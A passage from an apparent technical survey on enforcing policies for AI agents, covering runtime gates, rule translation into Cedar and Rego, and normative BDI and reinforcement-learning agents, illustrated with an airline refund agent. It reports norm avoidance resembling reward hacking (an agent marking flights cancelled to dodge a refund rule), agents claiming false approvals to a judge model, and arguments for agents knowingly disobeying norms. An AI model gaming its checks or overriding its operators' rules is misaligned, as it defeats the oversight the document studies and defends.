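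In N5, the refund corresponds to the request, and the message corresponds to the delivery. Shutting the agent down before the deadline would not send the message either. This is consistent with Ray's theorem, which assumes that the gate can block every action in the sequence.

Another of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. The airline could likewise refuse new refunds while any notice is overdue. That would put pressure on staff to fix a broken email system, but it would not send the missing notice, and it would delay other passengers' refunds. For N5 itself, the airline needs the timer and alert from the previous section.

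### Which rule sets a program can analyse

Before a policy takes effect, the airline may want to run a program that checks whether each rule can ever block anything. A rule that can never block anything probably contains a mistake, such as a condition that no refund can meet.

Ray shows that a program can answer this question for limits on running totals. The problem is in PSPACE, which means that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, although the analysis may still take a long time. There are infinitely many possible totals and accounts, but the program can reduce them to a finite number of cases:

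- **Totals:** once a total exceeds every number that the rules compare it with, its exact value no longer matters. If refunds are in whole dollars, N2 needs only the totals from 0 to 500 and one more value for "above 500".
- **Accounts:** refunds to one account do not affect another account's total. If any account can exceed the limit, it can do so on its own, so the program has to examine only one.

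The method requires that totals never decrease and that rules compare each total only with a fixed number. The gate can handle a new day without resetting a total by starting a new counter for each date, if a trusted clock supplies the date. The same class of rules includes a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws access.

Rules with two counters that can also decrease are harder to analyse. Suppose the agent may end its shift only when there are no open refund requests and no open complaints. This rule is easy to analyse by itself, but two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray constructs a policy that runs a program one instruction per action and treats halting as the violation. The policy can block something only if the program halts, and no method can decide that for every program, so no analyser works for all rule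 sets of this kind.

A gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to run one instruction at a time. If the airline caps both counters, the obstacle to analysis disappears, because the analyser then has a finite number of states to search.

Basin and colleagues prove that a program can check whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a finite-state automaton or in a temporal logic with time limits. If the policy is enforceable, the program can also construct the monitor. For N5, the program would find a state in which a clock tick alone causes a violation. No program can check every policy written as a pushdown automaton, which has a stack of unlimited size.

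### Judging a program before it runs

Some language-model agents write and run a script instead of making each tool call separately. A gate that sees only the script has to judge everything the script might do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves that no rulebook can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that the rulebook must support each verdict with evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

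A script could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and make a forbidden $5,000 payment if it finds one. The script is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared. The general proof replaces this search with an arbitrary program and makes the payment only if that program halts. A rulebook that certified all the safe scripts would also identify every program that never halts, which no procedure can do.

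Confirming a violation is easier than confirming compliance. Anyone who runs an unsafe script for long enough will see the forbidden payment. But a script that has run for a year without making the payment might still make it tomorrow. For some other norms, evidence cannot settle every case on either side:

| Norm for a program | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm compliance in every case? |
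|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

For the norm about secrets, two runs whose outputs match so far may differ later. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped or may just be slower.

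Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would misbehave and the rulebook would be wrong. A correct rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program searches forever and does no harm. For a rulebook of n bits, the program is only about n bits long.

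With a step budget, the question becomes whether the script breaks the rule within its first T steps. A gatekeeper can always find out by running the script in a sandbox for T steps. A checker that is always right cannot be much faster in the worst case, because a script could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well within the budget, the script would have enough steps left to do this, and the verdict would be wrong. A much faster checker must therefore sometimes make a mistake or return no verdict.

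Such scripts are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 64-step test missed only two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These rates may not apply to scripts that language models write. An attacker who can influence a script can also try to make it one that the test misses.

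The theorem does not limit checks on single actions. When a script requests a refund, a gate on the refund tool checks the amount and the approval. The gate does not have to predict what the script will do, so the check is equally easy however complicated the script is. Pérez-Acle makes the same distinction, noting that a runtime monitor changes the execution instead of classifying the program.

The airline should therefore put its gate where refund requests arrive and treat any inspection of the script as an extra. The gate still has to cover every route to a payment, and Schneider warns that some ways of performing an action may be well hidden in a system.

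If the airline also wants to approve scripts in advance, it can accept only the kinds of script it knows how to check. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, works this way. It accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

### Sorting the airline's norms

To work in practice, a gate must also be able to get the facts it needs. N4 is a safety property, because an email that reveals health information without need breaks the norm when the agent sends it. But a person or a judge model (a learned model that decides such questions) has to judge whether the disclosure is needed, and either will sometimes be wrong. The airline could instead forbid any email that includes a field labelled as health data. This stricter rule is exact, but it would block a message telling airport staff that a passenger needs a wheelchair.

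*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes criteria for choosing which norms to check at runtime. A norm is a good candidate if a program can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is definite and needs little judgement, and mistakes are hard to reverse. In Koch's invented example of a purchasing agent, a rule requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 suits a runtime check, but a requirement that supplier rankings be fair should be handled through system design, audits and human review. The criteria are rules of thumb that Koch has not tested on a deployed system, but they fit the theory well. N1 and N2 meet them easily, as long as the airline keeps reliable records of approvals and refunds.

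| Norm | Can a gate enforce it? | Facts needed | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: approval above $200 | Yes | Amount and a genuine approval | Gate on each refund |
| N2: $500 per account per day | Yes, for refunds that pass through the gate | The account's total for the day and a trusted date | Gate with a counter for each account and day |
| N3: booking data only to the passenger or staff | Yes, as a rule about sending data, but not as a ban on every possible inference | Who the recipient is and where the data came from | Gate on each message, using provenance |
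| N4: no health information without need | Only as reliably as someone or something can judge the content and the need | What the email reveals and why the recipient needs it | Gate that consults a judge model or a person |
| N5: notice within 24 hours | No, but a timer can detect a violation | Time of the refund and evidence of the message | Timer with a reminder and an alert |

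## Translating written policies into formal rules

The airline could sort five norms by hand, but a real service manual may contain hundreds of sentences, many of which are not rules. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents. Of 2,116 statements, 64% were instructions to do or avoid something, and the rest were background, such as which web framework the project uses. Somebody has to find the rules in such a document and rewrite each one so that a policy engine can evaluate it.

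### From document to rules

A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the document into clauses that each make one demand, and keep the original wording with each clause.
2. Mark the clauses that concern actions a program can observe.
3. Name the facts that each of these clauses depends on, and where the facts will come from.
4. Write the rule.
5. Check the rule against the definitions of the tools it governs.
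6. Have a person who knows the policy review it.
7. Record every clause left out, with the reason.

Most clauses concern observable behavior. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, 83% of the rules concerned something visible in files, commands or network connections. The rest included rules such as "explain your reasoning before changes." In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) judged that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the requirements in the policies of three agent benchmarks, usually by checking the arguments of a tool call. The other requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense.

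A policy writer can sometimes make a clause enforceable by rewriting it. One airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but most people who want compensation will phrase their request differently, so the airline has to decide whether the precision is worth inconveniencing customers.

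The facts needed to formalize a rule often come from outside the document. Only 26% of the observable rules in the software projects named every command and path they relied on. A program cannot check "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules into a format with slots for scope, conditions, exceptions and required evidence, which makes missing information easier to notice.

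To apply N3, which limits booking data to the passenger and staff, a gate needs the recipient's address, the booking that the email draws on, the passenger's address in that booking, and a list of current staff. With default deny, the rule could be:

```
permit send_email(to, booking)
when to == booking.passenger_email
  or to in active_staff_addresses
```

Emails without booking data would need a permission of their own.

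Checking rules against the tool definitions catches many errors. The compiler in *NOMOS* has a language model propose rules, but the model must pick each condition from a fixed list. A table records which arguments each condition reads and which tools can make it true, so ordinary code can test whether a rule could work. This code repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline policy and 13% of the 53 for a retail policy. One candidate blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have used any tool. Another required the customer's approval before the agent checked a flight's status. A larger model made some of the same mistakes.

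Code of this kind cannot check whether a formal rule means the same thing as the sentence it translates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that the text and the formal policy should agree on every decision, but concedes that nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous. For example, the airline policy in *NOMOS* requires the customer's confirmation before a change. An unguarded agent broke this policy in 66.3% of the changes it made if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" covers every change the agent has just announced. Somebody at the airline has to choose between these readings, which is why the procedure includes a human reviewer.

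That reviewer can see from the list of omitted clauses what the gate will not do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking that each relevant requirement has at least one rule, because a system cannot enforce a condition that its policy omits.

### Three ways to get N3 wrong

If the translator drops the line about staff, the default-deny gate refuses every email to a colleague, and the airline hears about it within a day. If the policy instead permits all email and relies on prohibitions, leaving out N3 causes no refusals and no complaints. Someone would find the omission only by comparing the clauses with the rules, or by sending booking data to a stranger as a test and seeing it go through. Such omissions are common. In *NOMOS*'s retail simulation, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate came from two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

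The translator can also give a term the wrong scope. It might read "the passenger" as anyone in the passenger database, which would let the agent send one customer's itinerary to another. Or it might count every address at the airline's domain as staff, including contractors' addresses. Both versions compile and give the right verdict on nearly all ordinary emails. Tests close to the boundary, such as an email to a passenger on a different booking, reveal the error. An overly narrow scope shows up sooner, because legitimate emails are refused.

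The third failure is a valid rule that never applies. Suppose the translator writes N3 as a prohibition on sending booking data when `recipient` is not an approved address, but the argument is named `to` in the email tool. Some engines treat a condition as false when its argument is missing, so the rule never blocks anything. The log then shows no refusals under N3, just as it would if the agent had always complied. Comparing the rule with the tool's definition reveals the mistake, as does a test that tries to send a forbidden email.

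*NOMOS* reports an example of this problem in simulated Slack tasks. One rule checked an argument that did not exist in the tool it applied to, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. After an automatic repair, no attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because the broader replacement rule refused too much.

A formal rule can also block more than the written policy intends. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a rule that forbids a transfer if there was another in the last minute. If the rule matches requests instead of completed transfers, it matches the request it is checking, and the agent can never transfer anything.

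Test results need careful reading because, under default deny, a permission that never applies passes every negative test. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translated access rules into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Of the policies its pipeline accepted, 95.3% compiled. The resulting Rego passed 98.9% of negative tests, which normally check that the policy refuses what it should, but only 82.2% of positive ones.

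### Generating Cedar rules with a generator and a critic

Mondl, Maisel and Brock automated most of the procedure in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026). Their pipeline turns an agent's system prompt, tool descriptions and any policy documents into rules in Cedar, Amazon's access-control language.

Ordinary code first turns the tool descriptions into a schema, which lists the actions, data types and fields that a rule may mention. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro in the experiments, then drafts a set of rules. Two critics examine the draft:

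- The hard critic is Cedar's own software. It rejects syntax errors and fields missing from the schema, and it flags rules that conflict or can have no effect. The generator gets the error messages and may retry up to three times.
- The soft critic is a pair of calls to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric.

The loop ends when the rules pass both checks. A policy engine outside the agent then enforces them, so no language model is used to reach the verdict.

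The evaluation used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had generated one with 88 rules, using language models and an automated hazard analysis. Mondl and colleagues report that Hong's team wrote checks by hand for 23 of the 88 and that the pipeline's rules cover substantially more, but they give no count. Their appendix lists rules for 17 numbered clauses, but one clause can contain several of the 88 rules, so this doesn't show how many of the 88 are covered. Hong and colleagues considered 57 of the 88 relevant to the agent's behaviour and 34 of those enforceable by code. By that estimate, even a perfect translation could add only about 11 rules to the 23.

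Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their policy engine. In 300 runs where the hand-written checks had been active, those checks left no violations of the 23 rules they enforced, but the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of the runs. The paper attributes this to the Cedar rules' broader coverage.

That is probably part of the explanation, but a block rate does not measure accuracy. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record. The study did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, so we cannot tell whether nearly every write broke the policy or the rules refuse nearly everything. The two rules that fired most often both required the user to confirm a write. A second model had transcribed some of the other rules from the program code of Hong and colleagues' server, not from the policy.

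The published rules also show how much meaning can change in translation. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once. Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so a separate program has to supply facts about the conversation. For the rule that a doctor must review allergies before prescribing, that program guesses whether the review happened by searching the user's messages for words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none". An earlier draft of another rule blocked urgent orders even when the user asked for them, contrary to the policy.

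Comments in the rule files list the policy clauses that have no rule and explain why, which is a good practice for others to follow. For example, the clause against filling in details the user did not give has no rule because checking it would require a program to judge the agent's text. The base policy permits everything that no rule forbids, so each omitted clause is a known gap in enforcement.

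### Rules written by o1, and what came later

In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) ran an early test of how well a model can write rules. They gave OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, a description of each agent and its tools, and three sample rules. For a coding agent and a household robot, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest.

The coding rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision (the share of blocked actions that were violations) and 70.96% recall (the share of violations that were blocked), so about 29 of every 100 violations get through. Someone relying on the rules would have little reason to suspect this, because nearly every refusal they checked would be justified, and a missed violation produces no refusal to check. If misses were independent, an agent that attempted ten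 violations would have a 97% chance of completing at least one.

The precision and recall labels may be swapped, however. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is the usual definition of recall. The 70.96% calculation includes safe cases, which matter for precision. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed fewer than 5% of violations, but about 29% of refusals were mistaken. The paper gives examples of both kinds of error. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. Another failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

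The rules o1 wrote for a self-driving car prevented the violation in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules passed all eight. In two of the failures, o1's rules got the response to traffic lights wrong. In the third, the rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. The rule against collisions worked but was crude, because it made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

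Later systems get better results by surrounding the model with checks. The compiler in *NOMOS* runs a fairly small open model five times and keeps the rules that a majority of runs agree on. The resulting gate cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in a simulated airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. The airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks on average, and the shop agent did about as well as before. The violation rates cover only the 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses that the researchers had encoded by hand for scoring.

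The problem of producing valid rules is now nearly solved. *Reparo* (2026) generates access policies from software repositories and feeds the validator's errors back to the model, after which 99–100% of the policies are valid. However, the policies match the expected decisions less often as a decision combines more conditions. For an airline, a refund rule with six exceptions is therefore a greater concern than N1.

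Measuring agreement requires correct answers to compare with, which real policy documents rarely include. *AutoCedar* (2026) builds each of its 200 test cases from a formal specification. A program compiles the specification into a correct Cedar policy, and a model rewrites the same specification as prose for the translator to work from. This prose is likely to be more orderly than a real manual.

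### Proving that the code matches its conditions

Some rules are easier to write as code. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a written request into a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes conditions that the function must satisfy, and a separate program tries to prove that the function satisfies them.

For N1, the function f would take the refund amount and whether a supervisor approved the refund. The precondition P might be that the amount is not negative. The postcondition Q would be that if f returns "allow", the amount is at most $200 or a supervisor approved the refund. The proof has to establish {P} f {Q}, which means that whenever P holds before f runs, f finishes and Q holds afterwards. If the model wrote 250 instead of 200 in the function, f would allow an unapproved refund of $225, which violates Q.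 The proof would fail, and the system would send the error back to the model for another attempt.

Two less demanding stages come before the proof. The system first looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates test cases and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, an existing verifier for Python, produces the proof.

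The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but it shows only that the function matches the conditions. If the model mistakenly wrote $2,000 in both, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to check the conditions by hand. This is still an improvement, because a manager can read a one-line condition more easily than a page of Python.

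The approach is weaker at runtime, when a language model also supplies the function's inputs by reading the agent's prompt, output and context. If the agent writes that a supervisor approved the refund, this model may record the approval as fact, and the proven function will then allow the payment. The gate in *NOMOS* avoids this because it ignores the agent's own claims.

On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. A simpler defence, in which a model judged each action directly, also reached zero, but it interfered more with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof stage. The experiment therefore supports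 generating and testing the code, but gives little evidence about what the proof adds.

### Letting agents write rules for the operating system

Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent is well placed to fill in the missing facts because it has read the project and been given the task. In their system, ActPlane, an agent translates "run tests before committing" into a rule that names the project's test command, and the operating system's kernel enforces it. A check on tool calls might miss a commit inside a script, but the kernel monitors every program the script starts.

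An agent that writes its own rules could write lenient ones. ActPlane therefore loads the user's or operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but not remove any. Only the rules loaded in advance count as a security guarantee. The rules the agent adds later help it comply, assuming it is trying to.

A coding agent translated all 607 of the software projects' rules that the kernel could enforce, at about three cents each. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. But in a test of 38 of the translated rules, ActPlane detected 77% of 114 violations. Rules that were too narrow missed violations, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false blocks. After seeing evidence of 28 failures, the agent fixed 26 of them with one round of revisions. The researchers reran only those 28 cases, so the result does not show how the revised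 rules would handle new violations or harmless actions.

A larger test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that tempt an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking credentials. A separate agent read only the task description and wrote rules before the work began. It found something to forbid in 303 tasks. Without ActPlane, the working agent behaved unsafely in 106 of the 361 tasks, and the rules prevented this in 78 of them (74%). The rules also intervened unnecessarily in 16% of the tasks that were already safe, or about 40 tasks.

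The 28 misses included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a separate service such as a database. The last group matters most for the airline because its agent works mainly through such services. The kernel can detect that the agent contacted the payment system, but ActPlane does not inspect the refund amount, so N1 still needs a gate on the refund tool.

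## Building norms into an agent's choice of goals and plans

A gate can block an unapproved $300 refund, but by then the agent has committed to a plan that includes the payment, and it may have told the passenger that the money is on its way. If the agent considers N1 while choosing a plan, it can ask a supervisor first. A programmer can build norms into a BDI agent's reasoning cycle at several points. An obligation can give the agent a new goal, and a prohibition can rule out plans. Norms can also affect how the agent ranks its remaining plans, or the order in which it carries out the ones it has adopted.

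### Adding goals and suppressing plans

In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck extended the interpreter of AgentSpeak(L), a BDI programming language, so that norms could change an agent's plan library. The agent receives norms as it does other information, so the norms can change while it runs. It adds a plan to fulfil each obligation it accepts, and suppresses any plans that would violate a prohibition it accepts. These changes last only while the norm is in force. The agent can ignore a norm when it first learns of it, but once it has accepted the norm, it cannot decide that breaking it is worth the consequences.

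If the airline's library contains one plan for paying a refund immediately and another for asking a supervisor first, the agent can still use the second when the first is suppressed. But N1 forbids the immediate plan only for refunds above $200. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, points out that the 2009 system can suppress either one exact instance of a plan or all of its instances. The airline would have to block immediate $150 refunds too, or write a separate norm for every forbidden amount.

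A different weakness of adding a goal is that the agent may pursue it too late. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a robot that searches buildings with other robots. Under one norm, a robot that has surveyed a room must tell the others before it moves to another room. If the programmer adds "tell the others" as a goal, the robot may not do so until three rooms later. If the programmer instead adds it as a rule that applies whenever the robot has surveyed a room, the robot may follow its existing rule for exploring, which also applies at that moment.

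Their solution is a layer between the robot's decisions and its actions. Once the robot has surveyed a room, the layer marks it as "waiting" and blocks any move to another room until it has sent the message. The layer can also start an action that a norm requires, which a gate cannot do. It works with many kinds of decision procedure, since it requires only the set of actions the agent may choose in each state. However, it handles only norms about actions, not norms about states, and it offers no guidance when every available action breaks some norm. The robot could also comply with the messaging norm by staying in the first room forever, so it still needs its own goal of searching the building.

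### Ranking plans by simulating them

Meneguzzi and colleagues' own system, ν-BDI, ranks the agent's options without changing its plan library. The agent updates its list of norms in force each time its beliefs change. When an event calls for a plan, the agent finds every applicable plan and every way to fill in its details. It then simulates each option step by step on a copy of its beliefs and counts the norms that the option would fulfil or violate.

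The example in the paper is a flood in area 1. The plan is to seal off area 1, evacuate its residents to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from nearby, which here means areas 2 to 4. The agent has six ways to fill in the plan:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to use nearby services | Score |
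|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Respected | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Respected | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Respected | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends services from area 4. It needs the simulation to arrive at this plan, because area 2 becomes unsafe only when the agent seals off area 1. Neither norm is in force before the plan starts, so a check against the current norms would have passed all six options.

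The full formula also includes the value of the goal:

utility = value of the goal + (norms fulfilled × reward per norm) − (norms violated × cost per norm)

A valuable enough goal can therefore outweigh a violation. To prevent this, the programmer can set the goal's value and the reward to zero and discard any plan with a negative score. The agent then never adopts a plan that violates a norm in the simulation. It may still violate one by accident when it acts, because every action in the simulation succeeds and has its intended effects.

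In this simple version, every violation carries the same penalty. An airline that used it would treat a late refund notice as equal to a leak of health information, and the agent could offset the leak by sending one notice on time. The airline would need a separate weight for each norm.

### Scheduling by deadline and priority

An agent may have a compliant plan for each of its goals but too little time to carry them all out. N-2APL, a language by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, assigns priorities to goals and to the sanctions for breaking norms, and looks for a schedule that meets the deadlines of the most important ones.

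Suppose the airline's agent has an hour to write an incident report, which takes 40 minutes, and to process three vouchers, which take 20 minutes each. It can do only one job at a time, and the report has higher priority. The agent writes the report and processes one voucher. It could have processed all three by skipping the report, but in N-2APL no number of lower-priority tasks outweighs a higher-priority one. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the language also assumes that the agent knows in advance how long each plan will take. That is unrealistic for a plan that waits for a supervisor, who might answer in a minute or the next morning.

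N-Jason brings similar scheduling to Jason, a widely used BDI language. Programmers annotate events and plans with deadlines and priorities, and extra steps in the reasoning cycle handle norms that come into force while the agent runs. Unlike N-2APL, N-Jason also takes norms into account when it selects a plan. Neither system can make a plan compliant by adding a step, such as buying a ticket before boarding a train.

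### Turning a norm into a goal with three plans

In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues proposed a method that lets an agent add steps to comply with a norm, knowingly violate a norm, and change its choice of plan because of a norm. They compared seven earlier approaches and found that none supported all three. Most of those approaches also needed a modified belief-desire-intention (BDI) platform, whereas the new method works on existing platforms.

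Their example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk, drive, use a ride-sharing service or take public transport. A norm requires passengers on public transport to have a valid ticket or else pay a fine. The programmer starts with the norm in ADICO form and follows four steps:

1. Turn the norm into a goal with three plans. The agent can violate the norm by doing nothing, comply by buying a ticket, or do nothing because the norm does not apply to it, as with a small child.
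2. Link this goal to the public transport plan at a point where the agent can still comply. If the only ticket machine is at the station, the link belongs there.
3. Attach the consequences to each plan, such as the price of the ticket or the risk of a fine.
4. Let the agent choose a plan to which it prefers no other. The consequences of the ticket plans also count towards the public transport plan, so the agent considers them when it decides whether to drive.

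In an invented example, an agent that cares only about money can either buy a $4 ticket or travel without one and risk a $100 fine. If the chance of inspection is 5%, travelling without a ticket costs 0.05 × $100 = $5 on average, so the agent buys one. If the chance falls to 3%, the average cost falls to $3, and the agent no longer buys one.

Now suppose the agent could also drive for $3.50 and arrive at the same time. An agent that doesn't know about the norm takes the train, because it appears to be free. At a 5% chance of inspection, an agent that knows about the norm drives, because the train costs $4 with a ticket and $5 on average without one. At a 3% chance, it takes the train without a ticket.

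Winikoff and colleagues do not want to reduce the decision to one sum like this, because people usually don't decide that way. Buying a ticket also means being a good citizen and not worrying about the embarrassment of being caught, and neither changes when inspections drop from 5% to 3%. The method therefore attaches a description to each plan, such as "medium speed, sustainable" or "cost of a fine, loss of reputation". The programmer then writes preferences between descriptions. These preferences must not be circular, but they don't have to rank every pair of options, so nobody has to put a dollar value on reputation.

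The worked example uses only part of this flexibility. The agent compares speed first and then cost, and ignores the loss of reputation. It does adjust the cost of the ticket according to how much it values spending on the public good. With a multiplier of 0.5, the $4 ticket above would count as $2, and the agent would buy it even at a 3% chance of inspection. With a multiplier of 2, the ticket would count as $8, and the agent would travel without one even at a 5% chance. These multipliers lead to the same two decisions with the paper's own numbers.

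The method makes norms fairly easy to change. To exempt young children, the programmer edits only the definition of a paying passenger. A norm that lets students buy cheaper tickets if they carry a student card needs four plans, because a student can violate it by having no ticket or by having a cheap ticket without the card. Both changes leave the rest of the agent's code almost the same. But Winikoff and colleagues have tested the method only on this small scenario and have not measured how much it slows an agent down.

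For a prohibition on an action, the programmer replaces each occurrence of the action with a link to the norm's goal. The airline could do this with N1. The agent would pay the refund anyway under the violating plan, withhold it under the complying plan, and pay it under the third plan because the amount is small or a supervisor has approved it. Because N1 has no "or else" stating the consequence of a violation, the violating plan has no drawback to weigh against a satisfied customer, and the agent will probably pay.

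Prohibitions on conditions remain the method's weak point, because they need look-ahead, which common BDI platforms lack. The programmer can instead forbid the action that leads to the condition, as with N2, but this can miss cases. If the programmer forbids boarding without a valid ticket, a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey still ends up on a train without one. ν-BDI has some look-ahead, because the programmer describes the effects of every action and the agent simulates its plans. Winikoff and colleagues mention adding something similar as future work, but they doubt that automating the placing of links is enough to justify describing every action's effects.

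### Learned agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in each situation, rather than choosing from a plan library. Neufeld adds norms to such an agent through a "normative supervisor", a separate program that uses the defeasible logic described earlier. Before each move, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into logical rules, works out which possible actions comply, and removes the others. The agent then picks the remaining action it expects to earn the most reward. If no action complies, the supervisor offers the ones that break the norms least.

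Neufeld tested this on the video game Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts, which normally earns points. In a miniature maze the agent ate no ghosts, but it won 46.6% of its games, compared with 68.5% without the supervisor, and its average score fell from 442 to 25. That maze has few safe places, so removing even one option often leads to defeat. In the full-sized maze, supervised agents won about 91% of their games, roughly as many as unsupervised agents, and ate between 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts per game. The logic program took about a millisecond per move.

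In the full-sized maze, the agent ate ghosts only when it had no compliant move, usually because it was trapped between two of them. The supervisor considers one move at a time, so it can let the agent walk into a trap where every move is a violation. Neufeld dealt with one such trap by adding a rule against entering a dangerous corner when a ghost was near, but noted that a designer cannot always write such rules in advance.

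Neufeld's second technique trains the agent to estimate each action's future reward and future violations. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes it, the agent first narrows its options to actions with acceptably few expected violations, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Neufeld found that training and filtering each had flaws and worked best together.

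Alcaraz builds on this technique in a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, which replaces Neufeld's supervisor with a judge containing a model of each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. After the agent acts, the judge checks whether the result conflicts with a norm. If it does, the stakeholder models supply arguments about whether the norm applies there, for example that a medical emergency excuses speeding. The judge accepts the arguments that no remaining argument attacks, rejects those that the accepted ones attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the argument for applying the norm survives, the judge reports a violation, and the agent learns to expect one in similar situations.

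A learning agent can exploit exceptions to a norm. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose the airline exempts refunds for cancelled flights from N1, and the agent can edit the field that records a cancellation. The agent might learn to mark flights as cancelled before paying refunds, which would keep its violation count at zero. The airline can reduce this risk by preventing the agent from changing the facts that the exceptions depend on.

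### Should an agent be able to break a norm knowingly?

Some of these systems let the agent decide that a violation is worthwhile, and others try to prevent this. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. Outside small, controlled environments, nobody can list every exception in advance, so an agent that always obeys will sometimes do harm. Their examples include a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that refuses to walk forward because a car is running a red light. Meneguzzi and colleagues make a similar case for rescue vehicles, which may have to break their operating rules to reach a critically ill survivor.

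Slavkovik and colleagues do not think that every violation deserves the same response. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Penalise it and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger is seriously ill | Record the violation but waive the penalty |
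| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that promote public health, and accept being banned | Penalise it and consider changing the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off | Penalise it and disregard it when reviewing the norm |

The proposal keeps the norms separate from the policy on penalties, so a justified exception is still recorded as a violation. An organisation that found it had waived the penalty for hundreds of violations of one norm would have good reason to rewrite that norm. But Slavkovik and colleagues have not implemented the scheme, and they assume that the institution judges each case correctly. The institution also relies partly on the agent's account of its reasons to tell a justified exception from direct disobedience. It checks that account against the evidence, but a language model can write a plausible justification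 for almost anything.

They also worry that digital systems make it impossible for people to break rules, which could infringe basic rights and suppress useful protest. This is a good reason not to have software enforce every rule on human users, but a much weaker reason to let a company's refund agent ignore the company's spending limits.

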